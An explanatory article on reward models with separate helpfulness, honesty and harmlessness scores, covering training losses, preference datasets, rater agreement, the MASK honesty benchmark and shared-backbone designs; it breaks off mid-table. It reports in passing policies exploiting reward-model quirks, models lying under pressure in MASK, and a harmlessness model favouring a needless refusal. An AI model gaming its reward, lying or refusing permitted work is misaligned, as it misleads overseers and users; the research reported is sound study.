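# Reward models with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and how conflicts between the scores are measured

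## What a reward model does, and why its score was split

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts how good the response is. Developers use its scores to train another model, called the policy, which is the language model people end up talking to. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models return one score per response, but some return several, one for each quality their developers care about, usually helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Separate scores let researchers count how often these qualities conflict, which they can't do with a single score.

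### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts with people's choices between pairs of answers, because most people can pick the better of two answers but nobody can write a program that computes whether an answer is good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes three steps for training a model, called the policy, to summarise Reddit posts. First, people compare summaries of the same post and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to predict their choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its summaries get higher scores. The steps can then be repeated with summaries from the improved policy.

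The middle step relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from it. Every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p = e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative. The probability then becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Maximising the probability of the choices people really made is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one comparison is

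$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the response the person chose, $y_r$ is the response the person rejected, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score the reward model gives to response $y$. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to lower the average loss over the dataset. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the human choice a probability of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to about 0.27 and the loss rises to about 1.31.

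The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the result. A score of 2 can therefore be judged only against the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The label also records which response a person preferred, but not why. It is the same whether they preferred the response because it was safer or because it was clearer.

### Backbone and head

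Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. The large shared network, called the backbone, takes the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ together as input and produces a feature vector $f(x,y)$, normally taken at the last token (the last word or word-piece). In an ordinary language model, an output layer converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces that layer with a head, a small layer that converts the vector into a score. In the simplest case, the head is one list of weights $w$, and the score is the weighted sum $r = w^\top f(x,y)$.

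*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this design, with a randomly initialized linear function of the language model's final embedding as the head. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) replaces the head in the same way and starts from the chat model's own weights so that the reward model has the chat model's knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the policy could give higher scores to made-up facts. The backbone holds nearly all of the parameters, so adding a second or a nineteenth head takes almost no extra computation.

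### Training the policy, and the price of drifting

In the third step the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. Training on the raw score alone tends to go wrong, so the objective also charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the policy from before reward training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind its InstructGPT models, maximises

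$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

with an optional extra term that keeps the policy good at predicting ordinary text. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from the training set and responses $y$ that the policy itself generates. $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference policy. The number $\beta \geq 0$ sets how much drift costs. If the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference policy to produce some response, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.3 from its score. Averaged over the policy's responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability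 distribution lies from another, which is why most papers call this the KL penalty.

The reward model is fitted to a limited set of human choices, so training can push the policy towards responses that score well for bad reasons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first model, using the second only to score the policy's responses. The two models gave similar average scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that the first model's average rose above the second's, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of the model it trained against. The policy can also collapse onto a single high-scoring response, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment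 of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, give as their reason for the divergence penalty. How strong the penalty should be is less settled. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which took less than 0.1 off a score at the divergences they saw, and they suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

The three criteria come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic. They called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and added brief notes on each word.

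A helpful system clearly attempts to do the task or answer the question, "as long as this isn't harmful", and does so concisely. It asks for details it needs and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest system gives accurate information and is calibrated, so claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is also honest about its abilities and, as far as possible, its internal state. A harmless system is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. Askell and colleagues expected ideas of harm to vary between people and cultures, and thought honesty was the most objective of the three criteria. They wrote from the start that the best behaviour would be a compromise between the three.

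A constructed example shows how the three can come apart on one prompt. A user writes that the neighbours are away and asks how to pick the lock on their front door. Consider three possible responses, ranked on each criterion:

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete instructions, with guesses stated as fact | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B: partial instructions, with the doubtful steps marked as doubtful | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
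| C: a false statement that nobody can pick this kind of lock | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

A different response ranks first on each criterion, and no two responses fall in the same order on all three. An honest refusal would rank above C, but a reward model can only rank the responses it is given. The table leaves out a clause in the original definition, under which helpfulness counts only when it does no harm. With that clause, response A isn't helpful at all, and most of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness disappears by definition. Measuring the conflict requires defining helpfulness more narrowly, as only how well the response serves the request.

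Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict when a reward model compares answers. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web, and the other was long, fluent and subtly wrong. The model scored the wrong answer much higher. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt is a request about an email. A reward model trained only on harmlessness prefers a refusal on privacy grounds, while one trained only on helpfulness prefers the informative answer. A third, trained on both, also prefers the informative answer but gives it a lower score than the helpfulness model does.

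### Options that cannot be improved for free

When two criteria conflict, there is usually no single best option. There is instead a Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one criterion without losing on another. Suppose four policies each have an average helpfulness and harmlessness score out of 10. Policy P gets 8 and 2, Q gets 6 and 6, R gets 2 and 9, and S gets 5 and 5. Q beats S on both criteria, so S is off the front and there is no reason to choose it. P, Q and R are all on the front. Choosing between them requires a judgment about how much harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth, which measurement can't settle.

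Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind plotted their dialogue agent Sparrow and other agents by how often people preferred each agent's answers and how often people could provoke it into breaking a rule. Training on preference scores alone made the answers much more popular but also made rule-breaking more frequent. Adding a score for rule-following, together with adversarial prompts during training, gave the lowest violation rate of the variants they compared, and people still clearly preferred the answers to those of the untrained baseline. So even when two scores show a measured conflict, raising one doesn't always lower the other. A policy can improve on both if it hasn't yet reached the front, where raising one score means lowering the other.

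### How one score became several

InstructGPT used a single score and settled conflicts through its instructions to labellers. The instructions for training data put helpfulness to the user first, so the reward model learned that priority, although its makers put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness, but trained a single reward model, which they call a preference model, on the mixture. They didn't collect a separate dataset for honesty. Instead, they told the workers comparing responses for helpfulness to pick the more "helpful and honest" one. A model trained on only one of the two datasets did far worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of labels often conflicted. Training on the mixture still worked, and it worked better in larger models.

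Glaese and colleagues later trained two separate models for Sparrow, one to predict which response people prefer and another to estimate the probability that the agent has broken a given rule, with 23 rules in all. Both were built from the same 80-layer language model with its lower 64 layers frozen, so they differed only in the top 16. Meta also trained separate helpfulness and safety models for Llama 2, reasoning that a single model would struggle to do well on both. Its results only partly support this. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators on 63.2% of pairs, against 56.2% for the safety model. On the safety test, the safety model led by only 64.5% to 62.8%, perhaps because the helpfulness model's training data also included safety comparisons.

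Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness earlier, during labelling, because they thought the tension between the two confused annotators. Their annotators ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one example, the prompt asked how to become a serial killer. One response gave a well-organised answer and ranked higher on helpfulness, while the other refused, warned of the legal risks and ranked higher on harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings.

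ArmoRM put the scores back into one network. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) attached a single linear layer with 19 outputs, including honesty, safety and helpfulness, to one backbone. They objected that nobody can see what a single score is made of. If 60% of a high score came from the response's length and only 40% from its helpfulness, a developer with separate scores could spot the problem and remove the part due to length.

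All of these systems date from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 and 2026, models with a numerical head are used alongside generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict, and general-purpose language models acting as judges. *RubricBench* (2026) tests all three kinds and still includes ArmoRM among those with a numerical head. Many judges now score against a rubric, a written list of criteria that is often specific to one prompt. In an example that Lambert reprints, a request for five museum artefacts comes with ten criteria, from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to engaging language. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) notes that such judges take a lot of computation to run because they have to generate and apply the criteria each time.

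Meta's *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that rubrics, a newer method, still often combine separate qualities or list highly correlated criteria, which makes the judge less accurate. According to Tanwar and Atanasova, the older helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected still had over 28,000 downloads a month in October 2026, and developers had trained more than 500 public reward models on them.

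## Deciding what each score means and labelling data for it

What each score measures depends on how the raters who labelled its training data understood the criterion. Bai and colleagues mostly left that interpretation to their crowdworkers. For the harmlessness data, they asked workers to provoke harmful responses but didn't define harm. When Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited these data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), they found prompts about violent crime alongside one asking whether time only flows forward.

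*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explicitly defines harmlessness and helpfulness. A response is harmless only if, read together with its prompt, it creates no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. Helpfulness means only the quality, clarity and relevance of the information, whatever harm it might do. Measuring conflict between the two scores requires this narrow meaning. By these definitions, accurate instructions for making methamphetamine are both helpful and extremely harmful.

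### Ratings or comparisons

Raters can score each response or pick the better of two. NVIDIA collected both kinds of label for the same data. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then picked the better of the two responses to each prompt and rated how much better it was, from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie.

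*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared helpfulness ratings with annotators' choices between two responses. The choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons can apparently pick up differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to show. Some of these preferences may also reflect qualities other than helpfulness, because annotators were comparing whole responses.

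A comparison between two responses doesn't show whether either is good. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the responses that Bai and colleagues' workers had chosen as less harmful. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful, and workers had picked them because the alternative was worse. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to score incompetent responses as harmless, which would make harmlessness look more opposed to helpfulness than it needs to be.

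One remedy is to collect an absolute label as well as a ranking. The BeaverTails annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe before ranking the responses to each prompt.

### Human or AI raters

Human raters often disagree, more on some criteria than on others. NVIDIA used about 1,000 annotators for HelpSteer2, with at least three for each response, and measured their agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. With the weighting, a disagreement between scores of 0 and 4 counts much more than one between scores of 0 and 1.

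| Attribute | Kappa at first | After clearer guidelines and quality checks | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The improvement came partly from better instructions and partly from NVIDIA and its contractor discarding about half of all annotations. They kept the three annotations per response that agreed most, and finally removed responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The final figures therefore overstate how well people agree on an ordinary response. Coherence probably has a low kappa in part because almost every response was coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. When nearly all ratings are the same, chance agreement is high, which lowers kappa.

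AI raters are cheaper than human ones. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 then rated all 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each aspect, GPT-4 read a description of the five grades and all four responses together, then gave a reason with each score. The ratings don't include a score for harmlessness, and the researchers didn't set out to include safety-related conversations.

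To check GPT-4 against people, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of responses as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers. The students agreed with each other on only 55% to 58% of pairs, so GPT-4 agreed with them at least as often as another student would have. But the students judged which response was better overall, and only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether GPT-4's honesty scores match what people would call honest.

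Some later datasets combine human and AI labelling. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) labelled safety this way in *PKU-SafeRLHF* and report more consistent labels than in BeaverTails.

### Why HH-RLHF labels cannot give a conflict rate

Bai and colleagues' dataset, known as HH-RLHF, contains about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, which came from separate tasks. In one task, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response.

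When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the conversations by topic, the only topic they found in both halves was chat between worker and model. The helpfulness half covered subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, and the harmlessness half covered subjects such as digital piracy, relationships and alcohol.

A conflict rate needs two labels for each pair of responses. If $a_i$ is the response that raters prefer for helpfulness in pair $i$, and $b_i$ is the one they prefer for harmlessness, the conflict rate over $N$ pairs is

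$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Every pair in HH-RLHF has either $a_i$ or $b_i$, and none has both. The missing label might match the existing one every time or never, so the data fit any conflict rate from 0% to 100%.

Researchers can use a model to estimate labels that nobody collected. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness model in effect guessed the missing helpfulness labels for the harmlessness pairs, and its guesses agreed with the harmlessness labels far less often than chance. This is evidence of conflict, but not a count of conflicts, because the prompts were very unlike those the model had learned from. The conversations also continued from whichever response the worker picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to get better and harmlessness conversations tended to get worse. Bai and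 colleagues thought this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to collect harmlessness data by having workers choose the better response.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) started with fuller labels in *Hummer*, but their dataset has a similar gap. They had GPT-4 score pairs from UltraFeedback on six criteria: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. To reduce conflict between criteria, they then assigned each pair only to the criterion with the largest difference in score. Because each pair is labelled with a single criterion, the dataset can't be used to count conflicts within pairs.

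### Datasets with every criterion on the same responses

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF both label the same response pairs separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, as Dai and colleagues did in the sister project Safe RLHF. BeaverTails uses prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, with responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model. Its rules rank every safe response above every unsafe one for harmlessness, so the first-stage safety label partly determines the harmlessness ranking.

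PKU-SafeRLHF also records how serious the harm is, from minor to severe. Besides separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, it has a single preference that weighs the two together, so researchers can see how raters settle a conflict. A language model wrote most of the prompts, following instructions to cover every harm category and level of severity. A conflict rate from either dataset describes risky requests, and would probably be much lower for ordinary ones, such as requests for recipes.

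MultiPref covers more ordinary requests. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs of responses, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field. Every rater compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference.

Newer datasets don't always keep the criteria separate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer2, extends graded comparisons to more tasks and languages, but the comparisons are of whole responses, so they can't show a conflict between criteria. HUMAINE, a 2026 dataset, has people compare models on four criteria and then name an overall winner. One of the four is "Trust, Ethics & Safety", so a conflict between honesty and harmlessness wouldn't show up in the labels. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 51,000 of HUMAINE's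 comparisons.

| Dataset | Size | Raters | Type of label | Criteria | Same responses on every criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers | Comparison | Helpfulness (including honesty), harmlessness | No |
| BeaverTails | 361,903 comparisons per criterion | Crowdworkers | Ranking, plus safe or unsafe | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Yes |
| UltraFeedback | 255,864 responses | GPT-4 | Rating from 1 to 5 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | Yes |
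| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 comparisons | People and AI | Comparison, plus severity of harm | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 responses | Paid annotators | Rating from 0 to 4, later also comparison | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Yes |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | Crowdworkers and experts | Comparison | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness | Yes |
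| HUMAINE | Over 51,000 comparisons | People | Comparison | Task performance, communication style, interaction, trust and safety | Yes |

Like HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF is still used. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (July 2026) uses a 10,000-sample version of it.

### How raters can hide or exaggerate conflict

Even when every pair has both labels, rating errors can distort the conflict rate, and random errors increase it. BeaverTails workers agreed with each other on 81.7% of safety labels, but on only 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their HH-RLHF crowdworkers about 63% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

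Suppose each rater picks the wrong response on a quarter of pairs, at random. Two raters will then agree on $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of pairs, about the same as in BeaverTails. Now suppose the more helpful response is always the more harmless one too. If one rater labels each pair for helpfulness and another labels it for harmlessness, their labels will still differ on $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 37.5\%$ of pairs. Using several raters for each label reduces this false conflict.

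The halo effect, a bias in which raters who like an answer score it higher on everything, lowers the measured conflict rate. If one response is fluent but contains a made-up fact and another is dull but accurate, the fluent one should win on helpfulness and lose on truthfulness. A rater who is charmed by it may prefer it on both, so the labels show no conflict. If 30 of 100 pairs have a real conflict and raters do this in half of them, the measured conflict rate is 15% instead of 30%.

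Pan and colleagues ran a relevant test on MultiPref while studying a different question. They counted a response as the winner if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They applied this rule to each rater's own criterion labels, then to the average labels of the other three raters, and compared both results with that rater's overall choice. On the 2,707 judgments where both versions gave a winner and the rater had a preference, the rater's own labels contradicted the choice 16 times (0.6%), while the other raters' labels contradicted it 780 times (28.8%). The gap was about as large when the labels came from a single other rater, so averaging didn't cause it.

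This pattern fits a halo effect, in which people decide which response they like and then fill in the criteria to match. It also fits honest disagreement, in which raters differ over which response is more truthful and each tends to prefer the one they judge more truthful. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the MultiPref criteria as independently judged, but the same person labelled a pair on every criterion, so one overall impression could have influenced all the labels.

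HelpSteer2 is similarly ambiguous. Its helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer. NVIDIA says this is because newer models nearly always write coherently, so factual accuracy now decides how helpful a response is. A halo effect could also produce a correlation that high. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so any halo effect didn't reach every attribute. That doesn't rule out one between helpfulness and correctness, though, because raters have no obvious reason to see a longer answer as a better one.

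A partial remedy is to have one rater label helpfulness and another label harmlessness. One person's overall impression then can't influence both labels, but differences between the two raters will look like conflict between the criteria. Calculating the conflict rate with a single rater and again with separate raters would show how much it depends on who did the rating.

### Honesty and truthfulness

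Honesty is the hardest of the three criteria to label. A rater can check whether a statement is true, but can't tell from the text whether the model believes it. Even checking the facts takes effort. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

Most datasets avoid the problem by labelling something else. HelpSteer2 has labels for correctness, and MultiPref has labels for truthfulness. UltraFeedback has separate scores for truthfulness and honesty. Its truthfulness score measures whether a response sticks to the facts and the instructions without contradicting itself, while its honesty score measures whether the response acknowledges the limits of the model's knowledge, using phrases such as "I guess" or "probably" where they are warranted. To assess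 honesty, Cui and colleagues used questions with reference answers, so that GPT-4 could compare how sure a response sounded with whether it was right. This measures calibration, which is part of what Askell and colleagues meant by honesty, but it doesn't show whether a confident false answer was a mistake or a lie.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that separates the two. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Accuracy is whether the belief matches the facts. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

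1. The model answers a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, and then answers neutral questions about the same claim. The neutral question comes three times, with two indirect questions added for yes-or-no claims. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
2. A second language model works out which version of the claim each answer supports.
3. A program compares the answer under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the facts to measure accuracy.

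Suppose the poverty rate was above 5%, but a model writes in a press statement that it was below 5%. The statement is a lie if the model's neutral answers put the rate above 5%, and an honest mistake if they also put it below 5%. The text is the same in both cases, so a rater who checks the facts will mark it false either way. Under the same definition, a model can also lie by saying something true if it believes the opposite.

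Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (-0.60). Accuracy would therefore have been a poor substitute for measuring honesty in these models. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty largely to developers' design choices and later training.

MASK defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, though people still dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. The benchmark counts only explicit falsehoods, so it misses models that mislead by leaving something out. Its automatic verdicts matched the researchers' own labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples they labelled by hand.

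The larger difficulty is that MASK has to question the model that wrote the response, while a reward model gets only the prompt and the response. From that text, an honesty head can learn to predict whether a response is accurate and whether it sounds suitably unsure, but it gives a lie and a sincere mistake the same score if the prompt and wording are the same. Labels made by questioning one model would apply only to that model, and they could become wrong if further training changed its beliefs.

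## Building the model: shared network, separate heads and training losses

Few datasets label every response for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Developers who want all three scores therefore usually merge several datasets and train on examples with missing labels. The common design gives each criterion its own small head on a shared network and leaves the missing labels out of the loss.

### One feature vector, several heads

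Each head applies its own weights, $w_j$ for criterion $j$, to the same feature vector $f(x,y)$ from the backbone:

$$r_j(x,y) = w_j^\top f(x,y)$$

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the vector has 4,096 numbers, so 19 heads add only about 78,000 parameters.

Suppose the labels are ratings. Let $t_{ij}$ be the rating of response $i$ on criterion $j$, and let $m_{ij}$ be 1 if that rating exists and 0 if it doesn't. The masked loss is

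$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \sum_j m_{ij}\,\big(w_j^\top f(x_i,y_i) - t_{ij}\big)^2$$

If a response has a helpfulness rating of 0.75 but no honesty rating, and the model predicts 0.60 for helpfulness, the response adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the loss, whatever honesty score the model gives it. Setting the missing honesty rating to zero would instead train the honesty head to score every response in the helpfulness data as dishonest.

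For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss replaces the squared error, again with one term for each criterion that has a label. The chosen response can differ between criteria, so in the lock-picking example the loss trains the helpfulness head to score one response higher and the harmlessness head to score the other higher.

Let $z = f(x,y_A) - f(x,y_B)$ be the difference between the shared network's features for two responses. A linear head $j$ with weights $w_j$ scores response A higher if $w_j^\top z$ is positive, so two heads conflict on a pair when their signs differ. Two heads never conflict if their weights point in the same direction and always conflict if they point in opposite directions. At other angles, the conflict rate also depends on which differences $z$ occur, so the same model can have different conflict rates on different sets of responses.

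If masking limits the harmlessness head's training to risky prompts, the head still gives a score to a recipe, but nothing in training has corrected that score. Any conflict between the harmlessness score and the other scores on recipes therefore depends on extrapolation.

### Separate models or a shared backbone

The alternative is to train a full model for each criterion, as Meta did for Llama 2, but this multiplies the memory and computation needed. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared the two designs in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They trained one policy against three separate reward models and another against one backbone with three heads, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward in both cases. A larger reward model, used in place of human judgement, scored the two policies about equally, and the shared version needed less memory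 and time. But all the heads predicted the same overall preference, so the experiment doesn't show that sharing a backbone works as well when the criteria conflict.

Heads that share a backbone also share its mistakes. If the backbone's features don't encode that a date is wrong, neither the honesty head nor the helpfulness head can lower the response's score for it. Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding by Gleave and Irving that the uncertainty estimated from such heads was only weakly related to the model's error. Agreement between two heads on one backbone is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between two separately trained models.

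Sharing can also cause interference, where learning one criterion makes the model worse at judging another. To look for it, Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small single-score reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half or both. In each model, they picked the 10% of neurons most active on its own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness lists overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random. When they switched off the shared neurons in the models trained on both halves, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that appeared on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

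They then copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed models, once from the helpfulness models and once from the harmlessness models. On harmlessness tests, the two sets of activations tended to move accuracy in opposite directions, with an average agreement of -0.5 on a scale from -1 to 1. On helpfulness tests the agreement was -0.04, which indicates almost no conflict. A model with two heads can give two answers, so it wouldn't have to resolve the conflict in its last layer, but both heads would still depend on these shared neurons.

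Anyone who measures conflict between the scores with a shared backbone could train a separate model for each score once as a check. If the conflict rate changes a lot, some of the measured conflict came from sharing the backbone.

### Freezing the backbone or training it

Freezing the backbone and training only the heads prevents the heads from interfering with each other. With fixed features, the masked loss splits into a separate sum for each $w_j$, and these sums share no parameters. Fitting the heads together therefore gives the same result as fitting them one at a time, so adding a verbosity head can't harm the honesty head. But a linear head can use only what the features contain. If a true statement and a plausible false one have the same features, no choice of weights will separate them.

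Training the backbone lets its features adapt, but then the losses for all the criteria update the same parameters. A criterion with 240,000 ratings will usually affect them more than one with 30,000, unless the developer reweights the loss.

A reward model's performance also depends on its starting weights. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the same comparisons from different 8-billion-parameter starting points. On their benchmark, which mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses, the reward model built from the base Llama model scored 64.9, and the one built from its instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. They also found that a reward model can be much less useful for RLHF if its backbone and the policy come from different model families, even if it scores well on the benchmark.

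One compromise is to use larger heads. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026), which judges research questions, keeps a 20-billion-parameter language model frozen and gives each criterion a small transformer that uses features from the last 50 tokens. These heads worked better than standard multilayer ones. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compares designs that include one where the heads feed into another head, which predicts an overall score.

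### Ratings or comparisons as the training target

A head can be trained on ratings with a regression loss or on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Converting ratings into comparisons loses information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Ratings also miss some preferences. For example, HelpSteer2's annotators often preferred one of two responses with equal ratings.

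Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA could compare the two losses fairly because their annotators had rated and compared the same responses. They started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and trained the Bradley–Terry models on 6,766 pairs. The annotators also labeled the strength of each preference, $s$, from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"), and the team tried two ways of using it in the loss. Both use $\Delta$, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, trains the model to make $\Delta$ about $s$ or more, while NVIDIA's scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by $s$.

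The models were tested on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the better response higher, averaged over several categories, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Training loss | Formula | Loss at $\Delta = 1$, $s = 3$ | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Bradley–Terry | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.31 | 91.5 |
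| Margin Bradley–Terry | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - s)$ | 2.13 | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | $-s\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.94 | 92.7 |
| Regression, five attributes | squared error | – | 92.4 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | squared error | – | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | both in turn | – | 93.7 |

With 2,985 test pairs, a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point, so the gap between 93.0 and 92.7 means little. The results also don't clearly show that predicting five attributes instead of one lowers the score. NVIDIA's team concluded that the choice of loss matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels. Training on ratings and then on comparisons did best, probably because the two kinds of label contain different information.

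The losses differ more in what the scores mean. NVIDIA's regression scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings, so a 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale, and those from NVIDIA's best Bradley–Terry model ran from -33.5 to 2.65 on the benchmark. A developer can therefore require a harmlessness score of at least 3 with regression heads, but would first have to put the criteria on a common scale with Bradley–Terry heads.

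### ArmoRM: 19 heads and a gate

ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues released in 2024, uses regression heads on a frozen backbone. They began with an existing single-score reward model built on Llama-3 8B, saved its features and fitted 19 linear heads on an ordinary processor. The ratings came from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
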